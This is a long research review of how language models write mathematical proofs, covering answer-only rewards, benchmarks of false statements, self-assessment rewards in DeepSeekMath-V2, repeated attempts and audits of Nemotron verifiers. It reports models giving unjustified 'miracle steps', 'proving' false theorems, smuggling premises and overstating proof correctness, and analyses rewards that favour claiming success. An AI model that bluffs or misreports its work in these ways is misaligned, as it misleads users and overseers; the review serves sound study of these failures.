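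One miracle step comes from a problem about pairs of functions, *f* and *g*, from the positive integers to themselves. After two guesses failed, the answer-trained model tried *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1 without explaining why, and checked only *n* = 1. A mistake in the general case then gave it *n*² + 1 = *n* + 1, which is false for most *n* and would have ruled out the pair it had guessed. It still concluded that this pair was the only solution. The pair is the correct answer, so the solution would have received full reward if only the final answer were graded.

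Mang and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes remembers the answer from its earlier training. When they made it answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. This is only a correlation, and the two groups of problems could differ in other ways.

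Training on answers can also make the written reasoning less relevant to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut off each chain of reasoning at different points and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. If it hardly changes, the answer was effectively determined before the model wrote the reasoning.

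For the main model tested, the reasoning's influence on the answer fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzles. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and lets another model recover it improved both properties without reducing accuracy. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also found the most valid reasoning with a reward based mainly on steps, but its comparison used only 45 questions.

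Together, these experiments are good evidence that the choice of reward affects how soundly small models reason. But they all used problems with short answers, so applying the result to large models' olympiad proofs is an extrapolation.

### Proofs of false statements

An olympiad problem that begins "prove that" is almost always followed by something true. A model can therefore do well by trusting the question, and Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested what happens when the question is wrong. They had a model alter problems from 2025 competitions to make them false but plausible, and an IMO medallist revised the results. One original problem asks for all functions *f* from the integers that are at least 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers such that

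$$f(xy+c)=f(x)+f(y),$$

where *c* is a fixed positive integer. Only the zero function works. The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero function also does.

Given 504 false versions of math problems, GPT-5 "proved" 29.0% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.5%, Grok 4 43.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.2%. Mathematical ability doesn't fully explain these differences. Gemini and DeepSeek each solved about 48% of the original problems, yet DeepSeek "proved" nearly twice as many false statements.

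Difficulty still affects how often a model accepts a false statement. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, compared with 21.5% when it could. When it couldn't, it may have written a proof whether or not it had found one, as it does with hard true statements. The 21.5% is harder to explain this way because the model could prove the true version.

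The team calls this behavior sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. But in another experiment, they edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, and the rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points. Deference to the user therefore can't be the whole explanation. A general tendency to assume that a theorem in the conversation is true would fit both results.

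Telling the models to check the statement before proving it helped, most of all for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose error rate fell by 34.1 points. This is causal evidence that the model could often avoid the error but didn't by default. Most of the gain came from answers that proved the true version of the statement without telling the user that the original was wrong. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on examples of good behavior helped less, lowering its error rate from 55.6% to 51.0%.

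*Beyond Benchmarks* reports results for newer models on BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements made by altering results from research papers of February to April 2026. A model succeeds if it identifies the statement as false or says that it can't prove it. The table compares these scores with those on ArXivMath, a set of research questions with definite answers:

| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
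|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on ArXivMath, but GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high on BrokenArXiv. GPT-5.5 then beat GPT-5.4 by 34 points on BrokenArXiv but only 7 on ArXivMath. Something other than mathematical knowledge must account for much of this. OpenAI's training is an obvious candidate, but we can't tell from the scores what changed. Both benchmarks also use research mathematics, where a false statement may be harder to recognise than in an olympiad.

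### Why admit defeat?

Even if a model assumes that the statement it is asked to prove is true, it could still report that it hasn't found a proof, but answer-only training doesn't reward this. Admitting failure scores 0, while a guess that is right with probability *p* scores *p* on average, so guessing is never worse. Over many problems, this could train a model to finish every solution confidently.

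*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, on three research questions. All eight contained at least one essential claim without adequate justification, a failure the paper calls "premise smuggling".

One problem is to determine whether a certain random field from quantum physics is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no, but the model's answer was yes in all three attempts. One attempt relies on the false claim that the field is equivalent to a simpler one, presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of that proof follows correctly from the claim.

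Checking references wouldn't have exposed this error, because the model cited nothing for the claim. Of the 22 citations in the eight proofs, an automatic search matched 16 to real work and could neither confirm nor rule out the other six. A second program looked for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then used a model to judge whether the claim needed support. It caught unsupported claims in four of the proofs. The errors in the other four were mostly real theorems or formulas applied where they don't hold, with no such phrase to flag them.

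Eight proofs by one small model can't show how common the problem is, especially since the researchers audited the proofs themselves. The study also didn't test whether the model would have admitted failure under different training or instructions. Saying that the model lacks a habit of abstaining describes its behavior well, but the evidence that this is a separate cause is weak. It may simply result from the rewards.

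### Rewarding the proof itself

One possible remedy is to have a model grade each proof and use the grade as the reward. *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, an essay on the Lemmata blog, points out that if the grader accepts a bluff, training will teach the model writing the proofs to bluff. A grader that invents faults could have the same effect, since its criticisms would push that model to fix things that aren't wrong.

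Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent both. They first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for generally sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier predicts *s*′, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}}(s',s)=1-|s'-s|.$$

A verifier can still give a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that don't exist. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the cited errors were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this judgment raised the meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate.

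The proof-writing model, or generator, had a similar weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues responded by rewarding both parts:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Now *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, which is also *R*_Y, and *s*′ is the score that the generator gives itself. *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment, and *R*_format is 1 if the response has the required layout. The highest possible rewards, with full marks for layout and from the meta-verifier, are:

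| Verifier's score | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A generator whose proof fails now receives a reward of up to 0.24 if it reports the failure and nothing if it claims success. A correct proof always receives at least 0.76, so the generator can't increase its reward by deliberately writing a bad proof and reporting the failure.

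The reward still doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt accurately. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of getting 1 from the verifier and a 40% chance of getting 0. If the meta-verifier would accept any of the three claims equally, claiming 1 adds an average of 0.144 to the reward, claiming 0.5 adds 0.12, and claiming 0 adds 0.096, so the generator maximizes its expected reward by calling the proof correct.

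Whether the generator counts as honest also depends on the verifier's score. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, the generator gets a reward of 1.00 for claiming success and at most 0.76 for reporting the flaw. The team tried to make such misses rarer by retraining the verifier on harder proofs. In the last two rounds, they labelled these proofs automatically, by running the verifier many times and having the meta-verifier check the flaws it reported. A proof was labelled 1 if none of the reported flaws were confirmed, so a proof with a flaw that every run missed would have entered the training data as correct.

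Shao and colleagues report that the finished model usually identified the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete. The self-assessment reward was meant to achieve this, but they don't compare the model with a version trained without that reward. The improvement could also have come from training the same model as a verifier.

The Nemotron team largely copied this design in 2026 but dropped the self-assessment reward. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gives the weights as 1 for the proof and 0 for the self-assessment, without explaining the change. A model therefore gets no more reward for reporting that its proof failed than for presenting it as correct. The system used separate runs of its models to judge its proofs, and still reached the gold-medal cutoff at the 2026 IMO. This result can't show how removing the reward affected the system, because the base model and training data were also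 different.

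## Does longer thinking, or more attempts, produce sounder proofs?

Changing a model's rewards requires retraining it. Without retraining, the two simplest ways to use more compute on a proof are to let the model think for longer and to have it try several times. Longer thinking clearly helps when a shorter limit would have cut the model off before it finished, but there is less evidence that it helps after that. Extra attempts help on problems the model solves some of the time, as long as there is a way to pick out a good proof.

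### When the tokens run out

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 86.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with no output limit, 23.1% with 8,000 tokens, and zero with 1,000. On the AIME, an American contest with short numerical answers, all six models in the study scored zero with 1,000 tokens, and only three scored above zero with 4,000. A tight output limit probably also explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on IneqMath jumped when its limit tripled.

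These figures are for final answers, but a proof also fails if the model runs out of tokens before finishing it. One of Claude Opus 5's attempts at the 2026 IMO needed more than 256,000 tokens. This evidence doesn't show whether a model that already has room to finish would write sounder proofs with a larger token budget.

### One model at several effort levels

Many current models have a setting for how much they think, often running from "low" to "max". The cleanest experiment would be to give one model the same olympiad problems at every setting and have people grade the proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* doesn't make this comparison, because its main results list each model at a single setting.

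The closest result comes from Google DeepMind (2026), which reports that Gemini Deep Think scores up to 90% on the harder part of IMO-ProofBench as its inference compute grows. Luong and colleagues built that benchmark to test proofs, not just final answers. But Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, so giving it more compute isn't the same as lengthening a single chain of thought.

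Systems that also check and revise their work have scored higher on the same benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, but these results don't isolate the effect of longer thinking. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts gave Aletheia, an agent built on Deep Think, 95.1% on the harder part of the benchmark. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model SU-01's score rose from 57.6% to 70.2% with a loop of checking and revision.

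Two studies from late 2026 compare effort levels using proofs that a program checks, though neither used olympiad problems. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), models prove that specifications of real computer systems are correct. Every model did best at max effort, but raising effort from low to high made almost no difference. OpenAI's Astra had the same success rate at both levels, and its Sol model did slightly worse at high because of one problem. Sol never proved one specification, although it used more tokens and requests at each higher level. It proved another at every level, and high effort was the cheapest because it needed about half as many requests as low.

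*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) gave models ten theorems about computer programs. GPT-6 Luna proved none below high effort and eight at the top two settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved eight at low effort and all ten from medium upwards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each missed only one, at low effort, so the test was too easy to show whether the highest settings help them.

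These studies suggest that more test-time compute can help a model find proofs it would otherwise miss. They can't show whether it makes the remaining failures less misleading. A program rejects an unsound formal proof however much compute produced it, but readers of an ordinary written proof don't have that automatic check.

### Long chains that end badly

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated material from logic into a formal language, and its failed attempts typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its successful ones. The extra thinking may not have caused the failures, because a hard item can make an attempt both longer and more likely to fail.

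*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tries to separate the two by controlling the length. It compares long chains that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote of its own accord with chains whose length the experimenters forced:

| Length of reasoning, in tokens | Correct answers, natural length | Correct answers, forced length |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000–8,000 | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 52.1% | 52.4% |
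| 10,000–12,000 | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 47.3% | 48.2% |

The natural column has the same problem as the logic study, because harder questions may produce longer chains. The forced column is better evidence that extra thinking can do harm. On another set of problems, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest, so a fixed budget will be too long for some problems and too short for others.

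The exact lengths in these results won't carry over to current models. SU-01, a model of similar size, can reason for more than 100,000 tokens. The results also cover only final answers. A proof might benefit from extra thinking after the answer is settled, because the model could use it to fill gaps, and grading only the answer wouldn't measure that benefit.

A larger token budget also doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems into four levels by how solvable they are. On failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. The average fell from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, which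 suggests they gave up on each approach sooner.

The model that thinks longest is not necessarily the best at proofs. On the 2026 USAMO, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more than three times as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored far lower.

One reason that length doesn't guarantee soundness is that every needed step in a proof has to be right. If a proof has *m* such steps, and each is right with probability *q* independently of the others, the whole proof is sound with probability

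$$q^m.$$

If each step is independently correct with probability *q*, a 50-step proof has about a 61% chance of being fully correct when *q* is 0.99 and 8% when *q* is 0.95. Longer thinking therefore helps if it makes individual steps more reliable or finds a proof with fewer of them, but it makes an error more likely if it only adds steps to the proof.

*SCOPE* (2026) found this pattern in formal proofs that depend on many whole numbers. When a model only had to fill in the numbers, it got 94.5% of them right but got every number right in 39.6% of examples. Almost no complete problem passed the checker. In a separate comparison on an artificial task, doubling the thinking budget left accuracy at about 97.4%.

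### Telling the model to be careful

If a model skips steps out of habit, a reminder might be enough. Guo and colleagues tried this in 2025 on their 200 proof problems, most of them below olympiad level. One instruction told the model to reflect on its answer step by step. Another told it to reason rigorously and prove any non-trivial theorem it used. A third combined the two. The table gives the share of proofs that the model judge accepted:

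| Model | No reminder | Reflect on steps | Be rigorous | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The nine changes average to a gain of less than one percentage point. The largest were a gain of 4.5 points and a drop of 4.5 points, each equal to nine problems out of 200. With only one attempt per problem, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

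Guo and colleagues also picked the best instruction for each school level after seeing the results, which would have raised the three models' scores to 31.5%, 27.0% and 42.0%. These are upper limits, because nobody would know in advance which instruction to use.

Some of the gains may not come from better reasoning, because the judge penalizes using unfamiliar theorems without proof, and telling the model to prove them avoids that penalty. If the model lacks an idea that the proof needs, a reminder also won't supply it.

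### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt produces a correct proof. If *p* is 0.1, four attempts give a 34% chance of at least one correct proof, and 22 attempts give 90%. If *p* is 0.01, reaching 90% takes 230 attempts, and if *p* is zero, no number of attempts will produce a correct proof.

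The formula also counts a valid proof as a success when nobody can tell which attempt it is. Somebody who generates 100 proofs and submits one at random still succeeds with probability *p*. For short answers, a common solution is to take a vote and submit the most frequent answer. Voting doesn't work for proofs, because agreement on the conclusion doesn't show that the argument is valid. Four solutions to Matilda's tiling problem could all give the same wrong answer of 4048 tiles.

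An imperfect verifier limits what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose it passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones, and we submit a random proof from those that pass. If one attempt in ten is correct, 1,000 attempts produce about 90 correct proofs that pass and 90 incorrect ones, so we submit a correct proof half the time. Making 10,000 attempts doesn't change that ratio. If only one attempt in 100 is correct, about nine correct proofs pass along with 99 incorrect ones, and we submit a correct proof about 8% of the time. A proof that passes is therefore much less likely to be correct on hard problems, where we would most want to make extra attempts.

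Models' own statements aren't much help in sorting sound proofs from unsound ones. Dekoninck and colleagues looked at more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus and found that only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3.

Another option is to keep the attempt in which the model was most confident, as measured by its token probabilities. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that this works on average for programming problems but fails on hard ones. On problems the model got right less than 20% of the time, it was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. They did better by favouring attempts that began with low confidence and ended with high confidence, which raised accuracy on one programming test from 65.7% to 69.7%. They tested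 this on code and final answers, so it may not work for proofs.

### Best of eight, as of 2025

The Open Proof Corpus includes a direct test of best-of-*n* on proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose among them in several ways. In the simplest, it labelled each proof correct or incorrect, and the procedure kept any proof labelled correct. In another, it scored each proof from 0 to 7, and the procedure kept one with the highest score.

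The other two methods compared proofs in pairs. One was a knockout tournament, which needs only seven comparisons for eight proofs. The other was a Swiss tournament, which compares proofs over several rounds without eliminating any and uses a statistical model to convert the results into ratings.

A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. Choosing a proof by labels or scores raised this to 36%, and the best tournament raised it to 47%. The Swiss tournament did only about three points better than the other kind.

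On the 60 problems for which people had marked all eight proofs, results stopped improving beyond about five attempts when proofs were chosen by label or score, but kept improving when they were chosen by tournament. This is probably because several proofs can tie for the top label or score, and a direct comparison can still separate them. On a set of 134 problems, the Swiss tournament added 17 points.

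Because humans marked the proofs, this is unusually good evidence that more attempts can produce sounder proofs. However, o4-mini is an old model, and its successors start from a much higher level.

### Four attempts on ComBench

ComBench gives a more recent picture of how much there is to gain. For each problem, Zhang and colleagues took the highest of a model's four marks and averaged the results:

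| Model | Average attempt | Best of four | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.4% | 75.3% | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 74.0% | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53.5% | 72.1% | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.2% | 62.1% | 16.9 |

These are upper limits, because the best of the four attempts was chosen using the judge's marks. The judge had a marking scheme and often a reference solution, neither of which would be available for a new problem. Choosing the highest mark also favours attempts that the judge marked too generously.

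Kimi K2.6 gains the most from extra attempts because its attempts vary more. On the half of the benchmark that requires a witness, its score rises from 63.4% on a typical attempt to 83.7% when only the best of four counts, while GPT-5.5's rises from 68.4% to 77.7%. Programs can check witnesses, so picking out a good attempt is most realistic on this half.

GPT-5.5 fully solved 34 of those 50 problems (68%) at least once in four attempts. It fully solved 21 (42%) in all four attempts and 13 in only some of them. It never fully solved the other 16.

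These figures can't come from a single success probability that applies to every problem. Solving 42% of problems four times out of four would require *p*⁴ = 0.42, so *p* would be about 0.81. But then

$$1-(1-0.81)^4\approx 0.999,$$

and GPT-5.5 would have solved nearly all 50 problems at least once. Working backwards from the 68% instead gives *p* ≈ 0.25, which predicts that the model would solve almost nothing four times in a row. The problems must differ a great deal. Many are easy for GPT-5.5, and others are so hard that resampling rarely helps.

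Four failures don't show that a model can't solve a particular problem, since a model with a 10% chance per attempt would fail all four 66% of the time. The combined results for all ten models are stronger evidence. On at least 16 of the benchmark's 100 problems, including Matilda's tiles and the uphill paths, none of the 40 attempts was a full success. If each attempt had even a 10% chance, all 40 would fail only about 1.5% of the time. Newer models may be able to solve some of these problems, but more attempts by the same ten would be a poor way to solve them.

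### A different model instead of more attempts

Petrov and colleagues saw models repeat the same wrong strategy in all four attempts at a problem. Resampling may change a proof's details but not its main idea. If so, attempts from a differently trained model may help more than further attempts from the same one.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* tested this with three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. One was the released model. The second, RL, had further reinforcement learning on proofs. The third, SFT, had supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate proofs and critiques by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

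The test had 30 problems worth 210 points in total. The RL version judged every proof eight times and ranked the proofs for each problem. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the top-ranked proof for each problem. A problem counts as "accepted" if at least one of its proofs passed all eight of the RL version's judgments.

| Attempts per problem | Tokens, in billions | Accepted problems | Jury score |
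|---|---|---|---|
| 128 RL | 0.76 | 13 | 135 |
| 256 RL | 1.59 | 14 | 139 |
| 64 SFT | 0.80 | 7 | 121 |
| 128 SFT | 1.60 | 11 | 127 |
| 128 RL + 64 SFT | 1.55 | 15 | 159 |
| 128 RL + 128 SFT | 2.36 | 18 | 159 |
| 128 RL + 128 released | 1.06 | 13 | 140 |
| 128 of each | 2.67 | 18 | 158 |

Doubling the RL attempts added four points, while adding 64 SFT attempts instead added 24 for about the same number of tokens. An average SFT attempt used roughly 420,000 tokens, about twice as many as an RL attempt. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated proving in Lean, argues that researchers should compare systems by cost because the amount of computation in an "attempt" can now vary widely.

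The SFT version helped because it solved different problems, even though it scored lower than the RL version on its own, with the RL version as judge and 128 longer attempts. Of the 18 problems accepted from the pool with 128 attempts by each version, both solved six, only the RL version solved seven, and only the SFT version solved five. Doubling the RL attempts recovered only one of those five.

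The formula for repeated attempts shows why this matters. If RL solves a problem with probability *p* and SFT with probability *q*, then *a* attempts by RL and *b* by SFT all fail with probability

$$(1-p)^a(1-q)^b.$$

Suppose each RL attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001 and each SFT attempt with probability *q* = 0.02. With 128 RL attempts, the chance of at least one success is 12%. Doubling the RL attempts raises it to 23%, while adding 64 SFT attempts instead raises it to 76%. On a problem where the two probabilities are swapped, the RL attempts account for most of the chance of success.

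The two versions probably solved different problems because they were trained differently. The RL version was trained on problems that the released model already solved in one to three of four attempts, so it may mainly have become more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve. The SFT version was trained on another model's proofs, which could have given it new approaches. This would also explain why the released model's attempts added no accepted problems to the pool. The team didn't test this explanation directly.

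Varying the instructions seems to be a weaker source of diversity. The 128 RL attempts used eight prompts with different strategies, such as starting from lemmas or looking for counterexamples, and still missed the five problems that only SFT solved. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that varying the prompts, adjusting the randomness and mixing strategies did not improve on a simple vote. That result comes from final answers on problems that the model solved about 69% of the time, where voting already works well. Diversity could matter more when each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

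The same paper's system scored between 34 and 42 out of 50 over 21 runs with identical settings, so the four points from doubling Nemotron's RL attempts could be chance. The 24 points from adding SFT are harder to dismiss as chance, though they also come from a single set of 30 problems graded by a jury of models.

Adding the released model's attempts to the largest two-version pool lowered the score from 159 to 158, because extra candidates can change which proof the judge ranks first.

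## How reliably can a model spot an unsound proof?

Extra attempts help only if something can tell sound proofs from unsound ones, and for a new problem that is usually another model. The most detailed recent evidence comes from an audit of the verifiers in the Nemotron system. The strictest verifier panels accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs in a set weighted towards difficult cases, but they also rejected four-fifths of the correct ones. More votes didn't remove the remaining errors, because all three versions of the model made them.

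### Checking a proof with nothing to compare it to

An olympiad marker has a marking scheme and usually an official solution, but a verifier for a new problem gets only the problem and the proposed proof. The instructions in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* tell the verifier to check the key steps and any doubtful ones. If a step is wrong, it has to explain the error and how it affects the rest of the proof. It then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with 1 for a complete and correct proof, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. A proof that cites a published result must still prove that result.

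The same verifier can pass a proof once and fail it the next time because its output is sampled. The Nemotron system therefore collects 16 judgments of each proof, eight from the RL version of the model and eight from the SFT version, and accepts the proof only if all 16 scores are 1.

This rule is strict because a false accept does more harm than a false reject. Accepting an invalid proof ends the search for that problem, whereas a valid proof that is rejected stays in the pool, usually with a high average score, so the system can still revise it or submit it if nothing better turns up. In a test on 30 problems, five ended without an accepted proof, but the top-ranked proofs for those five still earned a total of 21 out of 35 points from a separate jury of models.

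Errors would have different consequences for someone who had only one proof and wanted a yes or no, because a false rejection would discard a correct solution.

### An audit of 300 proofs

To measure both kinds of mistake, the Nemotron team took 300 proofs from that test, including 25 that the panel had accepted and 275 chosen from across the range of verifier scores. Each of the three versions of Nemotron judged every proof eight times. The jury was the same three models that graded the team's tests of extra attempts, and a proof counted as correct only if they gave it 7 out of 7.

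The published rates correspond to 177 incorrect proofs and 123 correct ones, which gives the counts in this table:

| Panel | Votes needed | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 56 | 95 |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 22 | 44 |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 8 | 38 |
| Released + SFT | 16 of 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% | 6 | 30 |
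| RL + SFT | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 2 | 23 |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% | 2 | 21 |
| RL + SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 30 | 50 |
| RL + SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 45 | 85 |

No panel was best at both accepting correct proofs and rejecting incorrect ones. Accepting proofs that up to two of the 16 judgments rejected added 27 correct proofs but also 28 incorrect ones. Adding the released model's eight votes to the strict panel removed two correct proofs and no incorrect ones.

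The audit set contains an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates are useful for comparing panels but don't show how often a panel errs across all the proofs the system writes. The rates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0 to 2.7% for the 1.1% rate and 6.5% to 27.9% for the 17.0% rate.

Differences in training probably explain why some of the three versions are stricter than others. The SFT version learned from 236,360 examples of proof verification, while the RL version's extra training was in writing proofs. The SFT data also included 52,016 examples in which a meta-verifier assesses a verifier's report. Under the instructions used for those examples, a report that finds no errors counts as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious ones. These examples can therefore teach a model to avoid inventing faults, but they can't teach it to find faults that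 a verifier missed.

A jury of models used as the standard can overrate proofs. At the 2026 IMO, the jury and the system's own verifiers both estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The entire difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned only one point each. The jury may also have missed errors in the audit, in which case the true false-accept rates would be higher.

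### The proof that passed all 24 judgments

The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that the strict panel accepted. Another got 6 marks because of a minor formality with a quantifier (a phrase such as "for all" or "there exists"), though a marker could reasonably call that problem solved.

The remaining proof got 0. It claimed to find an optimum, but it relied on an invalid symmetry argument that the columns could be rearranged without affecting the result. The claimed optimum was also wrong, as an explicit counterexample shows. Yet each of the three versions of Nemotron had given the proof full marks in all eight of its judgments, 24 in total.

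In Matilda's tiling problem, a verifier could miss such a step if it checked only whether reordering the columns keeps one uncovered square in each row and column. It would approve the step without noticing that reordering can change the number of tiles. This is only a guess at what happened with Nemotron's proof.

Three models that share most of their training missed the error, but the jury caught it, so at least one model of the time could detect it.

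### Why more votes stop helping

Suppose a share *c* of invalid proofs passes every judgment that a verifier makes, however often it tries. Suppose each judgment passes any other invalid proof with probability *f*, independently of the rest. If all *k* votes must be favourable, an invalid proof passes with probability

$$c+(1-c)f^k.$$

The second term shrinks quickly as *k* grows, but the first never changes, so adding votes can't reduce the share of invalid proofs that pass below *c*. With *c* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.5, 50.5% of invalid proofs pass one vote, 7.2% pass four, 1.4% pass eight and 1.0% pass 16.

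Invalid proofs differ in their probability of passing a judgment. If a proof must pass *k* independent judgments to be accepted, the false-accept rate is the average of the *k*th powers of these probabilities. The rate can't fall below the share of invalid proofs that are certain to pass each judgment.

Adding a different verifier can lower this floor, because both must then accept a proof. In the audit, the RL version rejected six of the eight incorrect proofs that the SFT version accepted, but the released model rejected only two. The released model accepted 31.6% of all incorrect proofs, so it would be expected to reject five or six of the eight if its mistakes were unrelated to the SFT version's. Eight proofs are too few for a precise estimate, but the overlap suggests that the released model and the SFT version tend to miss the same errors.

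Extra votes also make it harder for correct proofs to pass. If each judgment passes a correct proof with probability *t*, all *k* do so with probability *t*^*k*. A verifier that is right about correct proofs 90% of the time sounds good, but

$$0.9^{16}\approx 0.185,$$

so a unanimous panel of 16 would reject 81.5% of them. This is almost exactly the rate in the audit, although real correct proofs also vary in how easily they pass.

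The same arithmetic shows why a slightly looser rule lets in so many bad proofs. An invalid proof that passes each judgment with probability 0.8 gets all 16 favourable votes only 2.8% of the time, but it gets at least 14 about 35% of the time. Many of the proofs that a looser rule admits are therefore convincing but have a flaw that only some judgments catch. The Nemotron team read proofs on which the verifiers disagreed and found that the lowest score often came with a real gap that the average had hidden.

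### What happens when there are many candidates

A low false-accept rate can still cause trouble in a large search. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, so all *N* of its proofs are invalid, and each passes the panel independently with probability *r*. As with repeated attempts at a correct proof, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

The Nemotron system writes 384 proofs of a problem in its first round and up to 1,728 over eight rounds. If *r* were 0.1%, the chance of accepting at least one invalid proof would be 32% after the first round and 82% after all eight.

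These figures are only an illustration. Using the audit's 1.1% would give 99% after the first round, but that would be misleading because most failed proofs are easier to reject than the audited ones. The system also ended its 30-problem test with no accepted proof for five problems, after up to 1,728 attempts at each. This would have been very unlikely if *r* had been 0.1% and the attempts independent, so the real rate on those problems was probably much lower.

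The attempts aren't independent either. If a model makes the same mistake in hundreds of proofs, the panel has hundreds of chances to miss it, but a panel that reliably catches that mistake will reject them all. For the same average *r*, repeated mistakes make the panel less likely to accept any unsound proof at all, but more likely to accept many.

Larger searches still make false accepts more likely on problems the model can't solve, where there is no correct proof to accept instead. In the 30-problem test, the panel accepted proofs for 25 problems. Of these, only the column-permutation proof had a serious error.

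### Comparing verifiers with human graders

Luong and colleagues compared models' grades with human experts' grades on the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. The models received the problem and the solution, but no reference solution or marking scheme, and had to choose one of the team's four grades. Each grade is about equally common in the set, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

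| Model | Chose the right grade | Average error, as a share of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% |

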